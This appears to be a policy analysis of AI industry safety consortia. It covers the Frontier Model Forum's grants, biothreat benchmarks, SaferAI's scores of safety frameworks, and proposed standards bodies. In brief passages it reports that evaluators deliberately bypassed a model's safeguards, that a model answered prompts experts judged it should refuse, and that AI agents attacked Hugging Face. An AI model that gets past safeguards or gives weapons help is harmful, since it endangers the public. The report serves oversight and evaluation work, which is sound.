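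Expert-level performance doesn't work as an alarm threshold either, because the first model to beat the median virologist, Gemini 1.5 Pro, came out in February 2024, more than a year before SecureBio published the test. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a third-party tracker, lists a score of 48% for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The test is now more useful for tracking progress, or for checking whether a model's safeguards block dangerous questions it could otherwise answer.

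Before crediting the fund with the test, an evaluator should ask SecureBio what it would have done without the grant. SecureBio already specialised in the subject and had at least one other funder for work on the test. The fund may have made the test possible, or only made it larger or earlier.

### The bacterial benchmark

The fund also paid Nemesys Insights, a consultancy, to develop a benchmark on bacterial weapons. Its researchers argued that existing tests mostly check whether a model gives correct answers about biology. They wanted to test for uplift, their term for help a model gives an attacker that ordinary search tools don't, and to cover every stage of an attack, including those that have little to do with biology.

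In *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models II*, Ackerman, Kallenborn and colleagues (2025) describe collecting more than 7,000 candidate prompts by searching the web, having people play the attacker, and mining existing benchmarks. They removed duplicates and prompts that could not reveal uplift, which left 1,010.

The prompts ask for long answers and have no answer key. This makes the dataset less dangerous if it leaks, but experts have to grade every answer. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot on one open model, left unnamed for security reasons. Fifteen experts rated 942 answers for accuracy, completeness, novelty, safety and how likely a user would be to accept them. Each expert received roughly 200 to 400 answers, so each answer got three to six ratings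 on average.

The developers concluded that their method was viable, but they were judging their own work and the pilot covered only one model. They had also deliberately bypassed most of its safeguards, so the result concerns what the model can do rather than what an ordinary user would get from it. With several ratings per answer, the developers can calculate how often the experts agreed, and a buyer should ask for that figure before paying for a second round of grading. If two biologists routinely give the same answer a 3 and an 8, a difference between two models' scores may only reflect who graded them.

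The cost of expert grading is probably the main obstacle to uptake. A developer can run a multiple-choice test overnight on every version of a model, but it can't reconvene 15 specialists every week. The benchmark has drawn some outside interest. *BioVeil MATRIX* (2026), a study of AI agents in biology, calls the framework an important step but criticises it for lacking a scale of how serious each kind of misuse is. For comparison, the BioVeil team used an older benchmark, WMDP, which it described as the most standard reference.

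Nemesys has also evaluated a model for at least one Forum member, Amazon. In *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), Amazon reports that Nemesys tested the model with 120 prompts and had three experts score each answer. The model answered 78 prompts directly, including 44 that the experts thought it should definitely have refused. Nemesys concluded that the model had a capability necessary, but not sufficient, to cross Amazon's threshold for biological threats. Amazon deserves credit for publishing an unflattering result. The same firm takes grants from a fund run by the Forum and does evaluations for one of its members, which shows how small this field is.

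SecureBio and Nemesys won grants again in the second round. Their earlier work is a good reason to fund them, but the Forum should be able to show that new applicants had a fair chance against them, for instance by publishing how many first-time applicants reached the final stage.

### Which risks get the money

To judge priorities, an evaluator can sort the grants by risk and compare the result with a list that the companies didn't write, such as the eight risks covered in the International AI Safety Report 2026. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the report, more than 100 independent experts contributed to it, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated its advisory panel.

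The table sorts the 11 second-round grants by title and the 24 technical documents that the Frontier Model Forum had published by September 2026.

| Risk in the international report | Grants | Forum documents |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | 4 | 5 |
| Cyberattacks | 3 | 5 |
| Loss of control over AI | 3 | 1 |
| Fake content and crime | 0 | 0 |
| Influence and manipulation | 0 | 0 |
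| Unreliable systems | 0 | 0 |
| Effects on jobs | 0 | 0 |
| Effects on human autonomy | 0 | 0 |

One grant and 13 documents don't fit any one row. Most of those documents concern general methods, such as how to set thresholds, and one is about nuclear security. Some placements are debatable. Three of the five documents under cyberattacks deal with protecting AI systems themselves, and a University of Toronto project on how groups of AI agents punish each other fits only loosely under loss of control. Moving these wouldn't fill the empty rows.

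If the second-round grants were of average size, biology received about $1.9 million and five of the eight risks received nothing. The first round focused similarly on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI. The Forum's standing workstreams also have a similar focus. The menu on the Frontier Model Forum's *Updates* page lists the four workstreams in its annual report and one on nuclear risks.

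The comparison is fairly favorable to the Forum, because the 2025 edition of the international report also discussed bias, privacy, copyright, the environment and the concentration of market power, none of which appears in the grant titles.

Comparing the calls for proposals with the awards reveals gaps that a list of winners alone would not. In December 2024, Meridian Prime asked for research on authenticating synthetic media, including whether people can strip out watermarks and content credentials. The Forum lists synthetic content among the second round's subjects, yet none of the 11 grant titles mentions it. In its cybersecurity call, Meridian Prime also invited studies that forecast how AI will change the number of attacks, but no title refers to forecasting. Perhaps the proposals were poor, or a grant covers the subject under another name. The Forum could clear this up by publishing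 the number of proposals and awards for each topic.

The eligibility rules also shaped the results. In 2024 the fund limited its grants to research on deployed versions of models, which was practical because outsiders can rarely access anything else. But most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in 2026 were running an internal research model, and an outside scientist could not have used the fund to study such a model beforehand. The one-year limit favours benchmarks over questions that take longer to study, such as what happens to people who rely on a chatbot for several years.

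### Explaining the gaps

Commercial interest may explain some of these priorities, but not all of them. In research on bioweapons and cyberattacks, the danger comes from a malicious user, and the usual remedy is a better safeguard on a product that stays on sale. Research on unreliable answers, lost jobs or emotional dependence may instead identify problems with ordinary, profitable use. But the virology test led to headlines about the donors' own models outperforming virologists, which their marketing departments are unlikely to have wanted.

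Expertise only partly explains the fund's choice of topics. AI companies know a great deal about cybersecurity and how their agents behave, but they aren't natural experts in virology, so they paid SecureBio. They could hire labour economists or psychologists in the same way. The companies also have a special advantage in studying manipulation and dependence, because they hold records of how people use chatbots. If the fund chose topics by what only the industry can contribute, these two would rank near the top.

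The strongest defence is division of labour. The Forum openly limits itself to severe threats to public safety, and a small fund does well to specialise. Other organisations cover some of the missing subjects. C2PA, for example, works on content credentials. There is also separate funding for alignment research, which aims to keep advanced AI under control. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has assembled £27 million for it, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. This government-run fund is well over twice the size of the AI Safety Fund, and its first round drew more than 800 applicants from 42 countries. Companies also fund research directly. Amazon, for instance, lists its research awards to universities in its safety framework.

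Division of labour excuses a gap in funding only if someone else is filling it. An evaluator can check by naming the other funder, finding out what it spends on the topic, and asking whether its researchers get the access they need. The excuse is strong for alignment and reasonably strong for synthetic media. It is weaker for reliability and for effects on users, where outsiders may have money but lack the companies' data. The Forum's members also chose its scope, so the scope explains why the fund didn't pay for a topic but doesn't show that the companies had nothing to gain by leaving it out.

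On balance, the fund's choices look like those of a specialised body whose specialty is comfortable for its donors. The topics alone can't show whether the donors chose that specialty because it was comfortable. Records of the discussions in which the donors settled the fund's scope, or a list of well-reviewed proposals that the fund rejected, would be better evidence.

### How the Partnership on AI picks its subjects

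The Partnership on AI has covered several of the subjects the Forum leaves out, including manipulated media and the effects of AI on workers. It also involves more kinds of people than the Forum does in choosing what to work on. When it filled its board in 2017, half the directors came from outside the founding companies. Its staff run the programmes, and steering committees with members from different sectors guide some of them. The committee on media integrity, for example, included the BBC, the human rights group WITNESS, Facebook and Microsoft, and advised on the deepfake detection challenge. For its work on sharing the gains from AI, the Partnership consulted labour representatives as well as economists and companies.

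This process evidently widens the range of topics. But as Access Now's departure showed, a diverse group of members can put a subject on the agenda and still fail to agree on what to do about it. The Partnership also doesn't replace the missing grants, since it mostly writes guidance and does its own research rather than paying independent laboratories. A funder who wants more research on jobs or manipulation could choose topics the way the Partnership does and pay for the research through a fund like the Forum's.

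### Does industry money bias research?

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a Cochrane review updated in 2017 by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It reported the differences as risk ratios, where 1 means no difference.

| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval |
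|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.19 to 1.37 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 |

If 50 of 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of 100 company-funded studies did. The effect of company funding on findings about harms is much less certain, because the interval runs from well below 1 to almost 3, which is consistent with anything from a large bias to none. AI safety research is mostly about harms, so this less certain result is the closest medical comparison.

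Lundh and colleagues found no sign that the company-funded studies used worse methods by the usual standards, and those studies were somewhat better at blinding. The difference could come from choices that such checks miss, such as testing a drug against a weak alternative or not publishing a disappointing trial. Companies may also tend to test products they already expect to work. An evaluator of AI research should therefore check more than whether a benchmark is technically sound, because the choice of comparison can determine the conclusion even when the measurements are correct. Meta's coding model, for instance, looks impressive compared with human virologists but unremarkable compared with other open models.

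The figures themselves don't apply to the AI Safety Fund. A drug company typically pays for a trial of its own product and hopes for a particular answer. The fund pools money from four rival companies and several philanthropists, and its grantees mostly build tests that anyone can apply to any model. A result that embarrasses one donor may please another, although all four companies would benefit if a whole category of risk looked small. On the other hand, medicine has trial registers that help people notice when a study has disappeared, and AI safety research has no general equivalent. AI safety researchers also often depend on the companies for both money and access to models.

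Evidence on research agendas applies better to AI consortia, because a sponsor can shape an agenda without anyone distorting a result. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, a 2018 review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, examined 36 articles, mostly on medicine, food and other health-related industries. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and found that, overall, companies favoured questions about products and activities they could sell. Another seven drew on internal company documents, which showed firms steering whole fields towards topics that supported their legal and political positions. These documents come disproportionately from industries that ended up in court, such as tobacco, so they show that such steering is possible but are weaker evidence of how common it is.

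Research on AI points in a similar direction. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, covers 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities. The companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, while their attention to problems in use, such as bias, declined. The researchers also found little work on persuasion, addictive features and the use of AI in medicine and finance. Those gaps overlap a good deal with the empty rows in the Forum's portfolio. But the study compares what companies and universities publish, so it can't show how accepting a company's grant affects an independent scientist.

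Unstudied questions, then, are more of a worry for the AI Safety Fund than false answers. A funder could test for both at modest cost. Grantees could register their plans before they begin, so outsiders would notice if a study never appeared. The fund could also reserve a fifth of its money for topics chosen by a panel with no company members. In a round the size of the second, that would be about $1 million, enough for two average grants.

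## Judging practice guides and common standards

Consortia publish documents on how developers can handle the dangers that research finds in AI systems, and these vary widely in how strict they are. A practice guide describes how companies do something. A specification sets requirements precise enough for an assessor to decide whether a company meets them. A standards body can also test products itself, approve auditors or penalise companies that fall short.

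In a guide to outside testing, for example, a consortium might write that developers often let external experts try a model before release. In a specification, it would require the developer to give an outside assessor at least 20 working days with the model and to publish the assessor's conclusions. A buyer can copy that requirement into a contract, where the sentence from the guide would be pointless. A standards body could choose the assessor and withhold approval from a developer that allowed only five days.

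None of these texts is automatically an international standard. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) uses that term for documents that are developed by consensus, approved by a recognised body and reviewed every few years. Such standards usually reflect decades of practice, which frontier AI hasn't had. That is a fair excuse for vague text about how to measure a new danger, but not about who signs off a release, because banks and airlines worked out that sort of thing long ago.

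### The Forum's technical reports

The Frontier Model Forum has published five technical reports for developers that write or apply frontier AI frameworks. The first four are in roughly the order a developer would need them.

| Date | Subject | What the developer has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2025 | Capability assessments | What dangerous things the model can do |
| 18 June 2025 | Risk taxonomy and thresholds | When a capability becomes too dangerous |
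| 30 June 2025 | Mitigations | Which safeguards then apply |
| 4 August 2025 | Third-party assessments | Who outside the company checks |
| 13 February 2026 | Advanced cyber risks | How to handle one particular danger |

The reports are best read together because their subjects depend on each other. An evaluator can follow a single danger, such as automated hacking, through all of them and look for the test, the threshold, the safeguard and the outside check. If the test measures the success rate on hacking exercises but the threshold is "significant help to attackers", nobody can tell whether a success rate of 40% crosses it, so the company decides case by case.

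The Forum's earlier work on frameworks was descriptive. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, which rates how AI companies manage risk, groups this work with analyses by the UK's AI institute and the evaluation nonprofit METR. All of these describe what existing frameworks have in common without scoring them. If common practice is poor, a company can match such a description exactly and still be unsafe.

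### Four tests for a text

An evaluator can find out how firm a guide or standard is by asking four questions about each recommendation.

**Could a member fail it?** The verbs usually make this clear. SaferAI quotes the phrase "may be updated if deemed necessary" from Google DeepMind's framework, and no conduct could breach that. Meta's framework has a much firmer passage. One of the outcomes it guards against is a model that breaks into a fully patched, company-sized network protected by multi-factor authentication, by itself and from start to finish. A test team can build such a network and check whether the model can break in.

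**Could an outsider verify compliance?** Anyone can check whether a company published a report, but checking whether it trained its staff or restricted who can copy a model requires an auditor with access.

**Does it demand more than members already do?** The evaluator has to compare the text with the companies' conduct just before it appeared.

A firm commitment means little if the company it binds can weaken it alone. xAI put specific capability thresholds in a draft of its framework, then removed them from the final version in August 2025. SaferAI notes that Grok 4, which xAI had released the month before, exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests. xAI may have had technical reasons for the change, but unless the company explains its edits, outsiders can't tell whether it was fixing a mistake or weakening its commitment.

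A short passage on third-party testing, the subject of the Forum's August 2025 report, shows how the questions work in practice. In OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, the company lists what assessments "increasingly need to disclose":

- the system that the assessors tested
- the tools it could use and the "harness", the software that gives it tasks and runs its actions
- the methods for getting the model to show its full abilities
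- the resources available
- the checks that the results are valid.

The items are well chosen. A dangerous model can look harmless if the assessors had only two days or if the test harness kept it from using a web browser, and a reader who sees only the score would not know. The wording is weaker than the content, because "increasingly need" describes a trend and so sets no requirement that an assessment could fail to meet.

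An outsider could easily check whether a published assessment covers all five items, but not whether the answers are true. OpenAI says it has already put these principles into practice with the US and British government testers, so the list mostly describes what it already does, but a developer that publishes only scores would have to change. OpenAI calls the list part of "our shared playbook" but doesn't name anyone else who would have to agree to changes.

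A small edit would fix the first problem: "Every published assessment must state how many hours the assessors had with the model and whether its safeguards were switched on." If a company left out either fact, readers could see that it had not met the requirement.

The same exercise works on a whole report. An evaluator can copy out 30 recommendations, mark the ones a member could fail, and then mark which of those an outsider could verify. If only two or three have both marks, the report is a description, even if it often uses the word "should". Two people should do the marking separately, because they will disagree about phrases such as "where appropriate".

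### Scoring the companies' own frameworks

SaferAI did a similar but much larger study of the frameworks that the Forum's reports are meant to improve. The December 2025 study covers the 12 companies that had published a framework after promising to do so at the 2024 Seoul AI summit. Six other companies, including Mistral AI, had made the same promise but not kept it.

The researchers scored each company on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and wording such as "we may consider" earned a lower score than "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two more reviewed all 780 results for consistency. The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and gave equal weight to four areas of risk management.

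Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Microsoft and Amazon each had 18%, the median. Cohere was last with 8%.

The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Peer ceiling | A typical weakness |
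|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% | No company commits to a process for finding kinds of risk not already on its list |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% | Every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it accepts |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% | Plans against loss of control are mostly research directions |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% | The median score for having an executive risk officer is 0% |

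The peer ceiling, which is the score companies' best provisions would reach if combined, is lowest for analysing and evaluating risks, at only 39%. The median score is one point lower for identifying risks than for analysing and evaluating them. The ceiling for governance is 75%, so the knowledge clearly exists, but most companies haven't used it. Seven of the 12 score zero on internal audit. In many frameworks it is also unclear who makes the final decision to pause development, or who can veto it.

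The percentages measure how close companies come to an ideal that SaferAI partly wrote itself, so Anthropic's 34% doesn't mean it is a third of the way to being safe. Siméon Campos co-wrote the study and was also the lead author on the framework its criteria come from. SaferAI discloses that it also helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

The researchers scored what companies had written rather than what they did, so a careful company with a thin document could do badly. A company could also score well by setting a threshold so high that no model would reach it. The ranking also depends on the criteria. Another project, AI Lab Watch, looks at safety practices more broadly and gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, whereas these researchers put Meta slightly ahead. Anthropic has since replaced the version SaferAI scored.

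The low scores on individual criteria are more persuasive than the totals because anyone can check them. SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind every score. For example, a reader could disprove its finding that no company defines its tolerance for risk by identifying one that does.

### What this implies about the guides

The six members of the Forum average 24% on SaferAI's scores, and the six other companies average 14%. This difference does not show that the Forum's guides raised scores, because its members include the largest and most experienced developers, which might well have scored higher without a consortium, and they helped to write the guides. Members' scores also range from 18% to 34% despite access to the same advice. At least one framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic's from May 2025, predates all but the first of the technical reports, so the study is better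 evidence of the problems the reports had to fix than of whether they fixed them.

It does show how the Forum could make its guides more demanding without asking for anything untried. If a guide describes what most members do, a company that follows it will score near the median. If the guide instead collected the best existing provision on each subject, a company that followed it could score 54%, three times the median. Companies could not easily dismiss these provisions as impractical, because at least one competitor has already committed to each. For example, Anthropic scores 75% for documenting an executive role responsible for risk, and the Forum could recommend that role to its other five members.

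Judging by their titles, the technical reports cover tests, thresholds, safeguards and outside assessment, but none is about how a company makes its decisions. Governance is where the typical framework falls furthest short of what other companies have already put in writing. It may also be the hardest subject for the Forum, since writing a guide on who can stop a release would involve telling the members' executives how to share their power.

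SaferAI also warns that several companies judge a model's risk relative to what competitors' models can already do. A common guide that endorsed this method could make the problem worse, because all the consortium's members could lower their standards together, each pointing to the others. A guide should tie at least some thresholds to the harm itself.

Legal penalties also give developers a reason to keep their safety frameworks vague, unless the state sets a minimum for what a framework must contain. California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains unclear. A promise of testing "as appropriate" is much harder to break than a promise of 20 days of outside testing. A vague guide from a respected consortium would make such wording somewhat easier to defend.

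By July 2026 the frameworks had become more detailed but not much stricter. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published updates as American and European deadlines approached. The institute judged that the frameworks still had "weak teeth", because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision-making authority. The Forum had published guidance on thresholds and third-party assessments about a year earlier.

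### Appia and reusable evidence

The Appia Foundation wants to write documents with requirements that a company can fail to meet. It is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts shared software and technical projects, and launched on 17 June 2026 with 13 members. Of these, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI develop AI models, while others, such as Siemens, Mastercard and Ericsson, mostly build AI into their own products and services.

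That mix is an advantage over the Frontier Model Forum. Companies that buy models want plenty of evidence about them, and companies that sell models would rather supply less, so neither side can write the requirements entirely to suit itself. But some members stand to gain from more assessment of any kind. Nemko sells testing and certification, Naaia sells compliance software, and Armilla AI works in insurance for AI. The initial list includes no consumer group or anyone else representing the people companies use AI on, although Appia's executive director, Craig Shank, presents those people as the ones who deserve proof that a system was properly assessed.

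Linux Foundation (2026) describes two layers. The "Requirements and Guidance" layer translates international standards and other frameworks into criteria for models, applications and processes. The "Assessment Enablement" layer helps assessors check whether those criteria are met. This separation is sensible because two assessors can agree that a model must resist jailbreaks and still reach opposite verdicts if one tries ten attacks and the other tries ten thousand.

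Appia also plans to let companies reuse evidence from their suppliers. Suppose a software company builds an appointment assistant for hospitals on top of another company's language model. Once the model's developer has shown that the model meets the relevant requirements, the software company can reuse that evidence and test only what it added, such as the connection to patient records. Hundreds of customers then don't have to repeat the same test. This could help small companies most, since they can least afford to test a large model themselves.

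Reused evidence can become outdated or no longer match the product, however. Mistral's models did better in MLCommons' benchmark with an output filter than without it, so evidence about the filtered version would mislead a customer who had switched the filter off. The risk also grows with the number of components. If a product relies on four components and the evidence for each has an independent 95% chance of still being valid, the chance that all four are valid is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A good specification would require each piece of evidence to come with the exact version and settings tested, an expiry date and a list of the changes that cancel it.

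At its launch, Appia offered a white paper and a promise to develop specifications. Anyone who sees a claim of "Appia conformity" should ask for the specification's number and date, and for the assessor's name. Without a numbered specification, the company can only mean that it belongs to Appia or supports its aims. The voting rules are also worth asking for, because they determine whether the model developers could block a requirement that the other members want.

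### The planned Standards Authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have discussed a firmer arrangement, reportedly a Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The plan has attracted a lot of comment, but the companies have confirmed very little of it.

On 15 September 2026, OpenAI said on the record that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). OpenAI said the idea came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who had proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organisation that oversees American brokerage firms.

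Most of the rest comes from unnamed people. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites such sources as saying that the companies intended to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The outlet has some credibility on this subject because its earlier article, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, reported the talks two days before OpenAI confirmed them.

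Other outlets add details but do not independently confirm the report, because they are retelling the same story. Stan (2026) writes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the name is tentative and that her publication has not verified the report. In the longest retelling, 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the Authority would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, accredit auditors, and spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises. Prothom Alo's *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* describes this last task as turning the promises into specific, testable criteria, which most frameworks lack.

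In September, the working group had still not decided who could join, whether the Authority would test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the US government centre that already does some testing. Names were circulating for the leadership, but nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list. One possible scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI, so the Authority would need clear rules on when an adviser steps aside.

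FINRA is only a loose model for what the sources describe.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's July proposal | The Authority, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's role | Supervises it | Backs it and is represented | None |
| Who takes part | Brokerage firms, by law | Frontier developers, voluntarily at first | Undecided |
| Checks on companies | Examines its members | Tests models before release | Undecided |
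| Penalty for failing | Fines, suspensions and bans | Later, no access to the US market | Not set out |

TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* quotes the first stage of Hassabis's version, in which developers could choose to submit their models "for review up to 30 days before release". No developer can fail this standard, because sharing is voluntary and "up to 30 days" sets a maximum, so even submitting a model the night before release would comply. Hassabis wanted the review to become compulsory once it had proved effective, and "up to" would then have to become "at least".

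One news aggregator has reported that the Authority formally launched, but no better source has confirmed this. In early December, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reported no new laws and no real enforcement 11 weeks after Anthropic's chief executive had called for a slowdown. It is safest to treat the Authority as a plan until one of the three companies announces a launch or the Authority publishes its bylaws.

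### The dispute over the Authority

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He wrote this on 13 September, before the details of the Authority came out, so he was criticizing the labs' cooperation in general. He doesn't dispute that AI needs guardrails, but he objects to who writes them and whose interests they protect.

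The charge is most convincing on the definition of a frontier model. The Authority would reportedly set the criteria for which models need assessment, so three companies would have founded the body that decides which of their rivals' models must be assessed. Some people in the industry fear that developers of open models, which anyone can download and modify, would have little say in the standards. Cohere has an interest here too, since it came last in SaferAI's study. But that result also illustrates Gomez's point, because the choice of which risks to include partly determines which companies look careless. Cohere's framework excludes risks such as self-replicating AI, on the grounds that research into them is still immature, and companies score higher on SaferAI's criteria if they cover them.

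Hassabis offered a partial answer in July, when he proposed a board with a majority of independent experts, seats for open-source representatives, and exemptions for start-ups and academic systems. Nobody has confirmed that the Authority would keep any of this. An exemption could also put a developer at a disadvantage. Hassabis expects developers to see testing as a mark of prestige, and the experiments on trust labels suggest that people think less of a product when they learn it has no label. A small developer should therefore be able to ask for an assessment at a price it can afford.

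Critics also object that the Authority would have no government supervisor. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most of FINRA's rule changes and can overturn its penalties. Without a similar supervisor, the companies that pay for the Authority could weaken its rules, and a member that disliked a verdict could presumably leave. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI. In September more than 20 countries and the European Union called for binding government oversight to replace self-regulation, according to The Straits Times' *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*.

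Stan reports that the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight and changed course when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standard-setting and auditing over a regulator that the president controls. The worry about presidential control is reasonable, but it supports independence from the companies as well as from politicians. A body funded by the developers and accountable only to them would still lack independence from the companies.

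A voluntary body can't do much about a developer that refuses to join. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, came close to conceding this at the end of November, when he wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law". A voluntary body can still do useful work before a law exists, for instance by trying out tests that the law could later require.

The cost to smaller companies is easier to estimate. If an assessment costs $1 million, a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue spends 0.01% of its revenue, while one with $10 million spends 10%. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, made this argument against Amodei's proposals for legislation, which he called "regulatory capture". He added that the problem is worse for companies with many small custom models than for a lab with a single model family, since each model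 could need its own assessment.

Exempting small companies solves this only if small companies can't build dangerous models, and safety advocates point out that they can. Exempting models by capability would be better. A cheap screening test could clear most of them, and only those that did surprisingly well would need the full assessment. The developer of an open model can't recall copies that people have already downloaded, which makes a check before release more important. But a rule that every developer must be able to withdraw its model would ban open release, whatever the model could do. A neutral standard would set a limit on the risk and let open and closed developers show in their own ways that they meet it.

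For now, the burden and the protection would both be small. 李 reports that neither Meta nor most open-model developers would be in the first round of assessments. 李 also cites a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum and doubted that another organisation would solve much, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by founding one. The three companies already belong to the Forum, so it is fair to ask what the Authority would do that the Forum can't. A good answer would be a power to penalise members, rather than another set of guides.

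### Auditors before standards

Some of the Authority's intended work may happen first under a voluntary accord that Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed at the White House on 29 September. The companies promised internal controls, external audits and board oversight, and agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, according to Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026). Three of the signatories, including Meta, are not reported to be planning the Authority.

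The signatories set dates for some of this in December. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes the White House as saying that the signatories would have "minimum internal standards for internal controls" by 31 January 2027. They would also hire an external auditor by the end of December and announce a timetable for technical controls to keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways.

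It would be clear if a company missed these dates, which makes them firmer than most of what the Forum has published. But "minimum internal standards" could mean almost anything, and if each company writes its own, an outsider can verify only that a document exists. The auditors are also due a month before the standards, so unless the signatories publish common criteria sooner, each company may have to agree with the auditor it is paying on what the first audit will check.

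## Measuring whether a consortium changed anything

Suppose every company that signed the White House accord hires an external auditor on time. The accord would still have had no effect on any company that had planned an audit anyway. An evaluator therefore needs to estimate what the companies would have done without the accord.

Companies that join a consortium also differ from those that don't. The Frontier Model Forum admits only developers with a record of safety work, so its members should look better than outsiders when they join. In other consortia, new members can look worse than outsiders, because a company with a poor record may have the most to gain from joining. According to Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, such codes have emerged in industries that the public and government see as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

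Laws and incidents can change everyone's behaviour at once, which makes a consortium's own effect hard to isolate. After the intrusions of 2026, every AI developer had a reason to check its test environments, whether or not it belonged to a consortium. A similar problem arose with 33/50, a voluntary pollution programme that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1991. Innes and Sam (2008) describe one study that credited the programme with significant cuts in pollution and another that argued the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time.

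### Comparing changes instead of scores

If an evaluator has safety scores from before and after a consortium began, they can compare how much members and non-members improved. Suppose the average scores out of 100 are:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 40 | 60 | +20 |
| Non-members | 30 | 45 | +15 |

effect = (60 − 40) − (45 − 30) = 5 points

Members gained 20 points and non-members gained 15, so the consortium's estimated effect is 5 points, though it would probably announce 20. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that members would also have gained 15 points without the consortium. The estimate can still be right if members start from a higher score, as they do here, but not if they were improving faster for some other reason.

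Nobody can prove that members and non-members would have improved equally without the consortium, but scores from earlier years help to check this assumption. If members gained 8 points and non-members gained 3 in the period before the consortium began, members were already improving faster by 5 points, and the consortium may have added nothing.

The result also depends on the unit. In the table, both groups raised their scores by 50%, so comparing percentage gains would put the effect at zero. Comparing how much each group reduced its missing points would favour the consortium, because members cut theirs by a third (from 60 to 40) and non-members by about a fifth (from 70 to 55). The evaluator should choose the unit before seeing the results.

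The estimate is also accurate only if the consortium doesn't affect non-members, which is doubtful when it publishes its guides for free. If 5 of the non-members' 15 points came from copying those guides, they would have gained only 10 points without the consortium. The consortium's true effect on its members would then be 10 points, twice the estimate.

### When there are only a few members

In a group of six, one company that improves by 30 points raises the average by 5, so a single new head of security could produce the whole effect in the example. Evaluating a small consortium therefore requires other kinds of evidence as well.

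To trace a consortium's output into a company's policies, an evaluator can pick a detail the company is unlikely to have invented itself, such as an unusual threshold, and compare archived versions of the policies from before and after the consortium published it. If the detail appears only afterwards, the evaluator checks whether it could have come from another source, such as a new law, and then looks for a company decision that depended on it. For example, xAI's mention of the Virology Capabilities Test in its safety framework is good evidence that the company took up the test, but it doesn't show that a score ever delayed a release.

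Comparing dates can show that a member influenced the consortium, rather than the other way around. Anthropic and its partners drafted a forerunner of the Forum's jailbreak scale, so finding the scale's dimensions in Anthropic's policies would not show that the Forum had influenced Anthropic.

When companies join a consortium at different times, an evaluator can use a staggered-adoption design, which compares each new member with companies that haven't joined yet. The Tech Coalition's Lantern programme suits this design fairly well because its membership has grown gradually. But companies choose when to join, and one that signs up after a scandal would probably have improved anyway.

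A consortium can measure its effect on members by choosing at random which of them get a new resource first. The AI Verify Foundation, for example, could give a randomly chosen half of its members a new testing tool six months before the rest, then compare how many faults each half fixed. No member would have to wait long, and the result would be far more convincing than a survey of satisfied users.

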